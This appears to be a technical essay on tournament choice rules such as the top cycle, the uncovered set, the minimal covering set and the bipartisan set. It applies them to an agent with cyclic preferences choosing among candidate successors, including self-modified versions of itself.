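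Voting theorists have a reason to accept this. *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (Brandt and Lederer, 2021) studies rules under which voters never gain by misreporting their preferences, given one standard way of comparing sets of winners. It proves that, under mild conditions, the top cycle is the only such rule that relies on pairwise comparisons alone and lets every candidate win in some election. Brandt and colleagues also report that no tournament rule can both prevent misreporting in this sense and always reject a candidate whom every voter ranks below another. An election may therefore have to risk accepting A− to remove the incentive to misreport. This reason mostly doesn't apply to an agent weighing its own criteria, because a criterion such as memory isn't a voter who could gain by misreporting which successor has the better memory.

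The agent could also keep using the top cycle but remove the soured options first. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) describes an agent with two preference relations. One contains the comparisons the agent finds easy and is sure about, such as preferring $10 to $5. This relation is transitive but may leave many pairs unranked. The other contains what the agent would choose from every pair, including the hard ones, and may have cycles. From any menu, the agent first drops every option it is sure is worse than another, then takes the top cycle of the rest.

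This gives the right answer on Menu 1. A is surely better than A−, so A− is removed, and the top cycle accepts A, B and C. All the soured versions on the larger menu are removed in the same way.

The model assumes that if the agent would choose X over Y, and Y is surely better than Z, then it would also choose X over Z. The same holds if X is surely better than Y and the agent would choose Y over Z. This condition is the reason for the assumption on Menu 1 that an agent which prefers C to A also prefers C to A−. It also keeps the two-step rule stable on finite menus. Without it, removing a rejected option Y could bring back an option Z that the agent had dropped only because Y was surely better. Since every accepted option beats Y, the condition implies that it also beats Z, so Z stays out.

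The two-step rule uses more information than which options beat which, so it isn't a tournament rule and doesn't have to treat D, on Menu 2 without E, as it treats A− on Menu 1. Nishimura and Ok's agent can reject A− and accept D, provided it isn't sure that A is better than D. To do this, the agent needs to know which of its preferences it is sure about. That shouldn't be difficult where it knows that one successor is a soured copy of another.

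### Recognising a top-cycle chooser from its choices

The economist Georges Bordes asked in 1976 how choices from pairs should extend to larger menus. His answer uses a condition called β+:

if x ∈ S(N), y ∈ N ⊆ M and y ∈ S(M), then x ∈ S(M).

In words, if the agent accepts x from a small menu that contains y, and accepts y from a larger menu that contains the small one, it must accept x from the larger menu too. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* restates Bordes's result in a simplified form: among the rules that follow a given set of pairwise choices and satisfy this condition, the top cycle accepts the fewest options.

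Suppose the agent accepts A from Menu 1. It accepts C from {A, C}, so β+ requires it to accept C from the full menu. It accepts B from {B, C}, so it must also accept B, and it accepts A− from {A−, B}, so it must also accept A−. Starting from any other option, the agent must still accept all four. On any menu, β+ requires the agent to accept every option that can reach an accepted one. Every member of the top cycle can reach every option, so the agent must accept the whole top cycle.

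So if accepting A− is unacceptable, β+ is the condition to give up. The last step treats the choice of A− over B as a reason to accept A− from the full menu whenever the agent accepts B there. But A− is a bad choice from the full menu because A is available, and A isn't in {A−, B}.

β+ doesn't identify a top-cycle chooser by itself. An agent that accepts everything from every menu of three or more also satisfies it, even when one option beats all the others and the top cycle would accept only that one. Ehlers and Sprumont (2008), in *Weakened WARP and top-cycle choice rules*, start from a condition that is easier to look for in a record of choices. WARP, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is a standard test of consistency in economics. Their weakened version says that if an agent selects x and rejects y from one menu, it never selects y and rejects x from another.

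An agent with cyclic preferences can pass this test. If it always picks exactly one option from each pair, passing means that everything it accepts from a menu beats everything it rejects. Its choice set is then one of the nested sets described earlier (the first group in the ranking, the first two groups together, and so on), and the number of groups included can vary between menus. For example, an agent that accepts everything unless one option beats all the others passes the test, but it accepts P and Q along with A, B and C.

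Ehlers and Sprumont show that adding further simple axioms forces the agent's choices to match the top cycle of one fixed tournament on every menu. If the agent picks one option from each pair, it is enough to add that it accepts nothing from a group whose members all lose to every option on the menu outside that group. This rules out continuing past the first group. *Top-Cycle Rationalizability* (Sprumont and Ehlers, 2005) had already given necessary and sufficient conditions for this kind of choice.

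An observer who knows every pairwise choice can also test whether the agent follows the top cycle rule. With five successors, ten pairwise choices determine the whole tournament, and the rule then predicts the choice set for each of the 16 menus with three or more options. If any prediction is wrong, the agent uses another rule.

The agent that first drops options it is sure are worse is harder to recognise, because an observer sees what it chooses but not how sure it is. Two agents who are sure about different things may make all the same choices. Nishimura and Ok show how to recover, under general conditions, the description that fits the choices with the fewest unsure comparisons. A separate paper, by Evren, Nishimura and Ok (2018), addresses which patterns of choice could come from such an agent.

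## The uncovered set

The top cycle accepts A− on Menu 1, even though A beats A− and also beats B, the only successor that A− beats.

An option X *covers* Y when X beats Y and also beats everything that Y beats. The *uncovered set* consists of the options that no other option on the menu covers. On Menu 1, A covers A−, and no other option covers anything. C beats both A and A− but covers neither, because both beat B and C doesn't. The uncovered set is therefore {A, B, C}.

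Fishburn proposed the rule in 1977, and the political scientist N. R. Miller proposed it independently in 1980. Brandt and colleagues trace the idea to Gillies's 1959 work on game theory.

Unlike beating, covering can't form a cycle. If X covers Y and Y covers Z, then X beats everything Y beats, which includes Z and everything Z beats, so X covers Z. An agent that starts at any option and keeps moving to an option that covers the current one must eventually reach one that nothing covers. The uncovered set is therefore never empty, and for each rejected option, the agent can justify the rejection by naming an acceptable successor that covers it.

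### Two wins are enough

In a tournament, an option is uncovered exactly when it can reach every other option in at most two wins. Suppose Y beats X. Then Y covers X unless X beats some Z that Y doesn't beat. Z can't be Y, because X lost to Y, so Z must beat Y. Y therefore fails to cover X exactly when there is a chain X ≻ Z ≻ Y. X is uncovered exactly when such a chain exists for every Y that beats it. X beats all the remaining options directly, so it reaches them in one win.

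The top cycle allows chains of any length, so it always contains the uncovered set. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* shows that both rules ignore some of the agent's preferences and accept every option that is unbeaten under the remaining preferences. The top cycle ignores every preference that lies on a cycle, while the uncovered set ignores only those on cycles of three. The preference for A over A− lies on a cycle of four (A ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A) but not on any cycle of three, so only the uncovered set takes account of it.

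The two-win form also gives a simple way to compute the set. Write the preferences as a matrix M, with a 1 in row X and column Y if X beats Y and a 0 otherwise. The entry in row X and column Y of M² is then the number of chains X ≻ Z ≻ Y. Adding M counts the direct wins, and adding the identity matrix I puts a 1 in each diagonal cell, since an option doesn't need to reach itself. An option is uncovered if and only if its row in M² + M + I contains no zero. For Menu 1 the result is:

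| | A | A− | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **A−** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The only zero is in the row for A− and the column for A, so A covers A−. The agent should therefore reject A−. With a thousand successors, ordinary matrix multiplication takes about a billion multiplications, which is still easy for a computer.

### A rule for one person's choices

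Gustafsson turns the idea into a principle of rational choice for a single agent, the Uncovered-Choice Rule. An agent may choose X if and only if no available option both beats X and beats every available option that X beats. This rule is more permissive than the Maximization Rule, which forbids X if any available option beats it.

Gustafsson credits the rule to Miller's 1980 article and to Schwartz's *Cyclic tournaments and cooperative majority voting* (1990). Both are about majority voting, and Schwartz's article goes on to propose a different rule, the tournament equilibrium set. Gustafsson introduces the Uncovered-Choice Rule with little argument, mainly because the Maximization Rule forbids every option on Menu 1. (Someone can still exploit an agent that uses it, through a series of trades.)

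Soured options provide a better argument for the rule. If the agent prefers A− to some Z, it should presumably also prefer A to Z. Nishimura and Ok place this condition on preferences the agent is sure about. Given the condition, A beats everything A− beats, so A covers A−. The rule then never accepts a soured copy when the original is available, however long the menu. On the menu with versions of A, B and C soured up to a hundred times, it accepts only the three unsoured ones.

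But the rule also rejects options that aren't soured copies of anything. An agent needs some further reason to reject those.

### What covering implies about the criteria

One possible reason applies when the agent prefers whichever of two successors ranks higher on a majority of criteria. Suppose each criterion ranks the successors without ties, and X ranks above Y on every criterion. Economists say that X *Pareto-dominates* Y, and call an option *Pareto-optimal* if nothing dominates it. If Y beats Z, it ranks above Z on most criteria. X ranks above Z on those criteria too, so X also beats Z. X therefore covers Y, so the uncovered set contains only Pareto-optimal options.

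The reverse isn't true, since X can cover Y without ranking above it on every criterion. But in *A note on the McKelvey uncovered set and Pareto optimality*, Brandt, Geist and Harrenstein (2016) proved that for any pattern of majority preferences, some set of criteria produces that pattern and makes every covered option Pareto-dominated. Their proof resembles McGarvey's construction, except that every criterion ranks each covered option below one particular option that covers it.

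A tournament rule selects the same options under this set of criteria as under any other that gives the same pattern of pairwise wins. It therefore has to reject every covered option to guarantee that no dominated option is accepted. This makes the uncovered set the largest tournament rule that never accepts a Pareto-dominated option.

Menu 2 without E shows what this costs. A beats B and D, and D beats only B, so A covers D. On the criteria that generated Menu 2, A doesn't dominate D, because the third criterion ranks D first. But three other criteria produce the same preferences among A, B, C and D:

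| | Original criteria, without E | Alternative criteria |
|---|---|---|
| First | C, A, D, B | C, A, D, B |
| Second | B, C, A, D | B, C, A, D |
| Third | D, A, B, C | A, D, B, C |

A ranks above D on every one of the alternative criteria. A tournament rule must treat the two agents alike, so it must either reject D for the first agent or accept a dominated option for the second. An agent that knows its own criteria can avoid this dilemma by removing the dominated options directly. The first agent would then keep D, which is the best of the four on one criterion. The Pareto argument therefore supports the uncovered set only for agents that know nothing beyond their pairwise preferences.

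The theorem also assumes that the number of criteria can vary. Brandt, Geist and Harrenstein found a menu of seven options with a single case of covering. Three criteria are enough to produce the preferences on that menu, but at least five are needed to produce them and also make the covered option dominated. An agent that knew it had exactly three criteria could therefore safely keep the covered option on that menu.

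### Combined menus and near-copies

The uncovered set satisfies γ for the same reason as the top cycle: combining two menus leaves every chain of wins in place.

The uncovered set is also composition-consistent, so adding variants of one successor doesn't affect whether the agent accepts the others. *Choosing from a Tournament* (Moulin 1986) gives an example that shows how much this can matter. Number the successors from 1 to 10 and suppose each beats all those with higher numbers, except that 10 beats 1. The top cycle accepts all ten, while the uncovered set accepts only 1, 2 and 10. Successors 2 to 9 count as variants because they all lose to 1 and beat 10. As a group, they form a three-way cycle with 1 and 10, and 2 is the best of the group.

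Any composition-consistent rule that ignores names must keep every member of a three-way cycle, so it has to accept 10, even though 10 loses to eight of the other nine. An agent that gives eight defeats more weight than one win is treating the near-copies as separate evidence against 10.

The rule also satisfies *monotonicity*. If the agent accepts X, and its preferences change only so that X beats something it used to lose to, the agent still accepts X, because the change doesn't break any of the chains that start from X.

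Moulin proved that the uncovered set is the smallest rule that satisfies γ and three other conditions:

- The rule ignores the options' names.
- Its choices from a menu depend only on the preferences among the options on that menu.
- If one option beats all the others, the rule accepts only that option.

The proof builds the full menu from small menus that each contain X, where X is any uncovered option. For each Y that X beats, the rule accepts X from {X, Y}. For each Y that beats X, some Z satisfies X ≻ Z ≻ Y, so X, Y and Z form a three-way cycle and the rule must accept all three from {X, Y, Z}. Together these small menus contain every option, so γ requires the rule to accept X from the full menu.

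The top cycle also satisfies these four conditions. But an agent that wants a choice set smaller than the uncovered set must give up at least one of them. If it wants to keep a tournament rule that chooses a clear winner when there is one, it has to give up γ.

### Looking again after discarding a candidate

On Menu 2, C covers E, because E beats only A and C beats both A and E. The other four are in the uncovered set. D is the doubtful case because it loses to A and can reach A in two wins only through E (D ≻ E ≻ A).

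Suppose the agent now discards E, which it has already rejected, and applies the rule again. Without E, D no longer beats any successor that beats A. A beats both D and B, the only remaining successor that D beats, so A covers D and the agent rejects D.

| | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| All five successors | A, B, C, D | E |
| After withdrawing E | A, B, C | D |

This violates α̂, so the uncovered set isn't stable. The agent has learned nothing new about D and its preferences haven't changed, yet it may become D if it picks a successor right after the first look, and may not if it first deletes the candidate it doesn't want.

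Someone who wants the agent to consider D could also add E to a menu of A, B, C and D, knowing that the agent will never choose E. E only has to beat A and lose to D.

C beats E and everything E beats, so the agent's own rule excludes E. A defender of the rule might reply that E still provides information, because D does better than A against E. But it is hard to see why losing to an option the rule excludes should weaken the case for A over D. Under the uncovered set, the agent can't both treat E as relevant when it judges D and discard E without consequences.

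Discarding rejected successors can remove others from the uncovered set, but it can never bring a rejected one back. Each rejected successor is covered by at least one accepted successor, which still covers it after other rejected successors are discarded. *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments* (2008) shows that a family of rules, including the uncovered set, shares this property.

Moulin gives Miller's proof that if no option beats all the others, the uncovered set has at least three members, and none beats all the rest of the set. Narrowing the choice to the uncovered set therefore always leaves the agent with another problem of the same kind.

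The number of looks can still matter a lot. Moulin also proved that any menu of three or more options with no overall winner is the uncovered set of some larger menu. His construction adds a shadow for each option, which beats that option but loses to all the other originals. Preferences among the shadows match those among the originals. Applying this to Menu 2 gives ten successors. The first look rejects the five shadows, the second rejects E, and the third rejects D. Repeating the construction produces menus that take as many looks as we like.

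### Repeating the rule until it settles

The obvious repair is to apply the rule repeatedly to its own choice set until it eliminates nothing more. This gives the *iterated uncovered set*. On Menu 2, it reduces the five successors to four and then to three, accepting A, B and C. Applying the iterated rule to its own choice set changes nothing, which restores one consequence of α̂.

But the iterated rule no longer satisfies γ. It accepts D from {B, C, D} and from {A, D, E}, since both are three-way cycles, but rejects D from their union, Menu 2. Moulin's result shows that the iterated rule had to violate γ, because it satisfies his other three conditions and accepts fewer options than the uncovered set.

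The more worrying loss is monotonicity, which Brandt and colleagues warn that repeated rules often violate. Six successors are enough to show the problem:

| Successor | Beats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5 |
| 2 | 3, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 5, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 6 |
| 6 | 1, 4 |

Every successor here can reach every other in at most two wins, so the iterated rule accepts all six. If successor 1 improves just enough to beat 6 and nothing else changes, 6 beats only 4, so 5 covers it and the rule eliminates it. Without 6, successor 2 beats only 3, so 4 covers it. Without 2 and 6, successor 1 beats only 5, so 3 covers it. This leaves 3, 4 and 5.

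Successor 1 was acceptable before it improved and unacceptable afterwards. This would be a serious problem for an agent that designs its own candidates, because fixing a candidate's weakness could cause the agent to reject that candidate. The ordinary uncovered set accepts successor 1 both times. Of the two faults, an agent might reasonably prefer the one on Menu 2, where the candidate's own merits never count against it.

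### Covering when there are ties

In a tournament, X covers Y if X beats Y and everything Y beats. An alternative definition requires that X beats Y and that everything that beats X also beats Y. The two definitions are equivalent when every pair has a winner, but they can differ when two options tie or the agent can't compare them.

The earlier menu, where P ≻ Q ≻ R and P ties with R, distinguishes four definitions of covering. *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation* (Miller 2006) lists all four among ten versions.

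| Version | When X covers Y | Accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Bordes | X beats Y and everything that Y beats | P, Q |
| Gillies | X beats Y, and everything that beats X also beats Y | P, R |
| McKelvey | X meets both the Bordes and the Gillies conditions | P, Q, R |
| Fishburn | Everything that beats X also beats Y, and something beats Y but not X | P |

P beats Q, Q beats R, and P ties with R. On the Bordes version, P doesn't cover Q, because Q beats R and P doesn't, but Q covers R, because R beats nothing. On the Gillies version, P covers Q, because nothing beats P, but Q doesn't cover R, because P beats Q without beating R. The McKelvey version makes covering harder, so its uncovered set includes every option that is uncovered on either of the other two. Fishburn's version doesn't require X to beat Y in order to cover it, so P can cover R even though they tie.

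Gustafsson's wording matches the Bordes version. On this menu it permits Q, although P beats Q and nothing beats P. The Maximization Rule would permit only P. This doesn't affect Gustafsson's use of the rule on Menu 1, which has no ties, but when there are ties, the Uncovered-Choice Rule can differ from the Maximization Rule even if some option is unbeaten.

Different definitions of the uncovered set can give very different results. Penn (2006), in *Alternate Definitions of the Uncovered Set and Their Implications*, considers voters dividing a sum of money who each care only about their own share. According to Miller's summary, the Gillies and McKelvey versions include every Pareto-optimal division, while the Bordes version includes only those that give something to more than half the voters.

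Ties also allow instability with fewer options. A tournament needs at least five, but *Normative properties of multi-criteria choice procedures and their superpositions* (2016) gives an example with ties that has only four, using a version of the uncovered set based on what beats each option.

As with the top cycle and the Schwartz set, the best version depends on what the ties mean. If the agent hasn't compared P with R yet, it has a reason to use the McKelvey version, because R might turn out to beat P, which would complete a three-way cycle and make all three acceptable. If the agent has compared them and is indifferent, Fishburn's version is more sensible, because Q and R each lose to something and P doesn't, so there is less reason to keep them. However, the Pareto theorem concerns the McKelvey version. An agent that adopts another version because of that theorem needs to check separately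 what the theorem implies for that version.

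## The minimal covering set and the bipartisan set

The minimal covering set and the bipartisan set are stable and exclude soured copies. The top cycle is also stable, but it includes soured copies. The uncovered set excludes them but isn't stable, because whether it includes D in Menu 2 depends on E, a successor it excludes.

### The minimal covering set

Dutta proposed the *minimal covering set* in 1988. It is the smallest group of successors that meets two conditions:

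- **Internal:** when the group is the whole menu, no member covers another.
- **External:** when any one outsider joins the group, some member covers that outsider.

As Brandt and colleagues explain the idea, the agent should have no reason to shorten its list and a reason against every proposed addition.

On Menu 2, {A, B, C} meets both conditions. The three form a cycle, so none covers another. If D joins them, it beats only B, while A beats both B and D, so A covers D. If E joins them, it beats only A, while C beats both A and E, so C covers E. No smaller set meets both conditions, because in any pair one member covers the other, and a single successor would have to beat all the rest, which none does.

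Outsiders join one at a time, so E is never present when the agent judges D. The agent therefore can't use the chain D ≻ E ≻ A, which was the only reason D was in the uncovered set.

More than one set can meet both conditions, so the definition also needs the word "smallest". In the earlier menu of six successors, where repeating the uncovered set kept all six, the whole menu meets both conditions because nothing covers anything and there are no outsiders. But {3, 4, 5} also meets them. These three form a cycle, and when each of the others is added separately, 3 covers 1, 4 covers 2, and 5 covers 6. The minimal covering set is therefore {3, 4, 5}. When successor 1 improves enough to beat 6, none of these comparisons changes, so 1 is excluded both before and after. Under the repeated uncovered set, 1 was chosen until it improved. The minimal covering set is monotonic, so a chosen successor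 is never dropped because it improved.

The definition requires every menu to have exactly one smallest group, and Dutta proved that every menu does. *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments* reduces the problem to showing that two groups with no member in common can't both meet the external condition. Suppose X and Y did. Then for any member of Y, some member of X covers it, some member of Y covers that one, and so on without end. By the definition of covering, each option in this sequence beats all the earlier ones, so no option repeats, which is impossible on a finite menu.

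### The bipartisan set

The *bipartisan set* comes from a game. Two players each name a successor without knowing the other's choice. If the agent prefers one of the two successors, the player who named it gains 1 and the other player loses 1. If they name the same successor, neither gains anything. (In the political version, the players are two parties choosing platforms.)

On Menu 2, the payoffs to the player who names the successor in the row are:

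| | A | B | C | D | E | Average against A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| **B** | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| **C** | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| **D** | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1/3 |
| **E** | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1/3 |

A player who always names the same successor can be beaten, because every successor loses to another. Suppose instead that a player names A, B and C with probability 1/3 each. The last column gives the opponent's expected payoff from each reply, which is 0 for A, B and C and -1/3 for D and E. If both players use this lottery, neither can do better by changing, so it is an equilibrium.

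The equal lottery on A, B and C is also the only equilibrium. In a game like this, an equilibrium lottery can't lose on average to any other lottery. A lottery that gave any chance to D or E would lose to the equal lottery, and an unequal lottery on A, B and C alone would lose to one of the three. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton, and independently Fisher and Ryan, proved that every tournament has exactly one equilibrium. The bipartisan set consists of the successors that have positive probability in that equilibrium, which on Menu 2 are A, B and C.

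The lottery can also be explained without the players. Whichever successor we compare it with, the agent is at least as likely to prefer the lottery's result as to prefer that successor. For example, the agent prefers A and C to D but prefers D to B, and the lottery produces A or C two times in three and B one time in three. An agent could use this lottery to make its final choice.

The probabilities don't measure how good the successors are, though. If A in the three-way cycle is replaced with three near-copies that form a cycle among themselves, B and C still have probability 1/3 each in the new equilibrium, and each near-copy has 1/9. An agent that kept only the most probable successors would drop every version of A just because there were several. Brandt and colleagues note that keeping only the most probable options also violates monotonicity. The bipartisan set itself is monotonic and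 composition-consistent.

### Where the two rules differ

In this game, X covers Y when naming X never does worse than naming Y and sometimes does better. De Donder, Le Breton and Truchon (2000), in *Choosing from a weighted tournament*, relate the top cycle, the uncovered set, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set to four ways of solving the game. Each set in that list contains the next. The minimal covering set and the bipartisan set therefore contain only uncovered successors, so they never include a soured copy when the original is available.

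The minimal covering set can be larger than the bipartisan set. In one example, successors 1 to 5 form a circle in which each beats the next two, and a sixth successor, X, beats 1 and 3 but loses to 2, 4 and 5. The equilibrium gives 1 to 5 a probability of 1/5 each, and X has an average payoff of −1/5 against that mix, so the bipartisan set excludes X. But no successor beats both 1 and 3, so nothing covers X, and the minimal covering set contains all six.

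An agent that uses the minimal covering set can justify each rejection by naming one accepted successor that covers the rejected one. An agent that uses the bipartisan set can't always do this. It rejects X because X loses to three of the five successors in the circle and beats only two. This reasoning gives the three defeats more weight than the two wins. An agent with cyclic preferences might accept it, but the idea of covering isn't enough to support it.

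An advantage of the bipartisan set is that no stable tournament rule is more selective. Brandt and colleagues prove that every such rule accepts at least half of the options on average and that the bipartisan set accepts exactly half.

Both sets are practical to compute. The equilibrium can be found by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. An algorithm by Brandt and Fischer then builds the minimal covering set from the bipartisan set. It finds each outsider that nothing would cover if that outsider alone joined the current group, adds the bipartisan set of those outsiders, and repeats until no such outsiders remain. In the example with X, it starts with 1 to 5, adds X, and stops.

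When pairs can tie, the game may have several equilibria. Dutta and Laslier's *essential set* contains every option that has positive probability in at least one of them. On the earlier menu where P ≻ Q ≻ R and P ties with R, always naming P is an equilibrium strategy, and so is naming P and R each half the time. No equilibrium uses Q, so the essential set is {P, R}. Unlike the Schwartz set, it stays the same when Q becomes unavailable. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) counts it among the stable rules.

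### Giving up γ

Both rules gain stability but violate γ. Like the iterated uncovered set, they accept D from {A, D, E} and from {B, C, D}, but not from Menu 2, the union of the two.

No tournament rule can avoid a problem of this kind. Suppose a tournament rule satisfies γ and so accepts D from Menu 2. On that menu, E could be a copy of C, soured enough for D to beat it. C beats E. The only successor that E beats is A, which C also beats, and the only successor that beats C is B, which also beats E. If the rule never accepts soured copies, it must therefore reject E. But if it also satisfies α̂, it can't accept D and reject E, because without E, D has the same position as A− on Menu 1.

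A tournament rule can therefore have at most two of three properties: γ, α̂, and a guarantee against soured copies. The top cycle lacks the guarantee, the uncovered set lacks α̂, and the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set lack γ. (The proof doesn't apply to an agent that removes known soured copies before using a rule, because it can tell D and E apart from soured copies.)

There is a good case for keeping γ. D is acceptable when the other options are B and C, and also when they are A and E. Combining the two menus adds no new options and doesn't change the agent's preferences. γ is also one of the two conditions that make up the ordinary standard of rational choice. Sen proved that an agent always chooses the unbeaten options under some fixed relation if and only if its choices satisfy both α and γ. Cyclic preferences already rule out α, so an agent that also gives up γ satisfies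 neither condition.

Brandt and Harrenstein argue that these are the wrong conditions. A choice rule selects sets, so they test its consistency on sets. The agent accepts all three options from {A, D, E} and all three from {B, C, D}. Since the two accepted sets differ, γ̂ doesn't determine what the agent should accept from the combined menu. D was acceptable in {A, D, E} because E beat A, the only option there that beat D. D loses its place in the larger menu because E is no longer a serious candidate.

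Preferences over sets may explain a stable rule's choices, but a defender of γ can reply that the agent will become only one successor. A preference for one set over another isn't obviously a preference about what to become.

In practice, stability seems preferable. Under the uncovered set, someone can make D acceptable by adding E, which the agent would never choose. Under a stable rule, new candidates can push out an accepted successor only if the agent accepts at least one of them. If it accepts none, every successor it now accepts was already on the old menu, and by α̂ it would have accepted exactly the same ones before. For example, D loses its place in {A, D, E} when B and C are added, and the agent accepts both B and C.

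This is a strong reason for an agent that can keep generating candidates to give up γ instead of α̂. An agent with a short, fixed list faces less risk from irrelevant additions and may reasonably prefer to keep D.

Neither choice lets the agent work through a long list in batches, keeping only the accepted successors from each. That would require *path independence*, a condition that the economist Charles Plott proposed in 1973:

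S(M ∪ N) = S(S(M) ∪ S(N)).

Path independence is equivalent to α and α̂ together, so an agent that follows cyclic preferences on pairs can't satisfy it. How the agent divides the list can therefore affect the result, just as the order of comparisons does in a three-way cycle.

Sen doubted that rational choice has to satisfy any such condition. A modest person may refuse the largest slice of cake, so which slice they take depends on the others available. Brandt and Harrenstein reply that the model may have left something out, and that this person is really choosing both a slice and what it leaves for everyone else. Similarly, if E's availability changed what it meant to become D, an agent could treat D differently with and without E and still be consistent. But nothing in the pairwise preferences on Menu 2 suggests that E's availability has this effect.

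### The Banks set, the tournament equilibrium set and Copeland's rule

The *Banks set* accepts the top successor in each group that the agent can rank without a cycle and that can't be enlarged without creating one. On Menu 2, these groups include A ≻ D ≻ B, B ≻ C ≻ E, C ≻ A ≻ D and D ≻ B ≻ E, so the rule accepts A, B, C and D. It rejects E because E beats only A, and C can be added above them both. If E is removed, the rule also rejects D, because D then beats only B, and A can be added above them both. The Banks set therefore has the same instability as the uncovered set.

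Finding the whole Banks set can take impractically long on large menus, but finding one member is easy. The agent goes through the successors in any order and keeps each one that beats everything it has kept so far. The last one it keeps belongs to the Banks set. If it starts with E, B and D, in that order, on Menu 2, it keeps all three and then rejects A and C, so D is in the Banks set.

Schwartz's *tournament equilibrium set* gives less weight to defeats by weak opponents. To judge a successor, the agent applies the same rule to all the successors that beat it, and those the rule accepts are its serious challengers. In *Minimal Retentive Sets in Tournaments*, Brandt, Brill and colleagues call a group *retentive* if it contains every serious challenger to each of its members. The rule accepts the members of every retentive group that has no smaller retentive group inside it.

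On Menu 2, C and E beat A, but C beats E, so C is A's only serious challenger. Similarly, A is B's only serious challenger, and B is C's. {A, B, C} is therefore retentive. Any retentive group containing D must also contain D's serious challenger, C, and hence A and B. E's serious challengers are B, C and D, so any retentive group containing E must also contain A, B and C. The rule accepts A, B and C.

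In 1990 Schwartz conjectured that every tournament has only one smallest retentive group. This turned out to be equivalent to the tournament equilibrium set being stable, so the counterexamples to stability also refute the conjecture. The first proof that a counterexample exists was probabilistic and didn't construct one. *A tournament of order 24 with two disjoint TEQ-retentive sets* (2013) gives a counterexample with 24 options, made up of two separate retentive groups of twelve with the same internal pattern. *A Further Step Towards an Understanding of the Tournament Equilibrium Set* (2016) proves that the conjecture holds for up to 14 options.

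An agent may never meet a counterexample. *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness* (Dickey and Terzoglou, 2026) proves that there is only one smallest retentive group whenever some option loses to at most four others. In that case the agent can also find an accepted successor quickly. But deciding whether a *particular* successor is acceptable is still PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

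*Copeland's rule* accepts the successors with the most wins. On Menu 2, C has three wins and no other successor has more than two, so the rule accepts only C. If the agent discards E, which the rule rejected, A and C have two wins each and the rule accepts both.

Near-copies can also decide the result. In the three-way cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, each successor has one win. Suppose three near-copies that form a cycle among themselves replace B. A now has three wins, each version of B has two, and C has one, so the rule accepts only A. Tripling C instead would make B the only choice, and tripling A would make C the only choice. An agent that can easily produce variants could get any of these results without changing any of its preferences.

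The table compares the rules. The columns for stability, near-copies and monotonicity follow the survey by Brandt and colleagues. A rule passes the near-copy test if it is composition-consistent. The last five rules fail γ by Moulin's theorem, since they accept only uncovered successors and sometimes not all of them.

| Rule | Accepts from Menu 2 | Never accepts a soured copy | γ | Stable | Near-copies | Monotonic | Quick to compute in full |
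|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | A, B, C, D, E | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uncovered set | A, B, C, D | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minimal covering set | A, B, C | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bipartisan set | A, B, C | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Banks set | A, B, C, D | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tournament equilibrium set | A, B, C | Yes | No | No, but known failures are rare | Yes | No, but known failures are rare | No |
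| Copeland's rule | C | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

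## When the options are future versions of the agent itself

A tournament rule uses only which options beat which, so it treats successors like any other options. But a successor will make choices of its own, and an agent that cares how things turn out will want to know what those choices will be.

Suppose the agent must soon take up one of three projects, A, B or C, and it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It can modify itself before deciding. A, B and C are now outcomes, and the successors are the versions of the agent that could choose among them.

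### Three repairs

The agent could remove the cycle by reversing one of its three preferences. This gives three possible repaired successors, R(A), R(B) and R(C), each named for the option it would choose.

| Successor | Preference reversed | Resulting ranking | Would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(A) | C ≻ A | A, B, C | A |
| R(B) | A ≻ B | B, C, A | B |
| R(C) | B ≻ C | C, A, B | C |

If the agent values a successor only for the project it would choose, comparing R(A) with R(B) amounts to comparing A with B. The agent therefore prefers R(A) to R(B), R(B) to R(C), and R(C) to R(A), so its preferences among the repairs are also cyclic.

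Every rule from the top cycle to Copeland's rule selects all three successors. To choose one, the agent needs a tie-break, such as a coin toss or alphabetical order.

For each outcome on any menu, the agent can imagine a successor that would choose it. If the agent judges successors only by the outcomes they would choose, its preferences among the successors match its preferences among the outcomes. A rule that rejects D from Menu 2 then also rejects the successor that would choose D. Gustafsson's examples about coffee can therefore apply to successors too.

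Changing as little as possible doesn't determine which successor to choose, because each repair reverses exactly one preference. (It does exclude some successors. One that ranked the projects A, C, B would also choose A, but the agent would have to reverse two preferences to become it.) An agent that knows how strong its preferences are could reverse the weakest. In Baumann's illustrative figures for Fred's lunch, Fred's weakest preference is for pizza over saltimbocca, and reversing it would lead him to choose saltimbocca. But some cycles have no weakest preference. In May's example of the three marriage partners, each preference is supported by two of the three criteria.

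In May's example, the rankings of R(A), R(B) and R(C) are the same as the rankings by intelligence, looks and wealth, so each repair has the same effect as ignoring two of the three criteria. If the three repaired successors voted on the projects by majority, they would reproduce the original cycle.

The agent could require that its successor endorse the choice, but this test doesn't rule out any of the three. R(A) prefers A to the other projects, so it would rather be R(A) than R(B) or R(C). Likewise, R(B) would rather be R(B), and R(C) would rather be R(C). The test is too easy to pass, since even a successor that wanted only the worst outcome on a menu, and would choose it, would pass.

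### Leaving the agent unchanged

The unchanged agent, U, is also an option. Its preferences are still cyclic, so they don't determine on their own which project it would choose. To compare U with the repaired versions, the agent has to know how U would choose.

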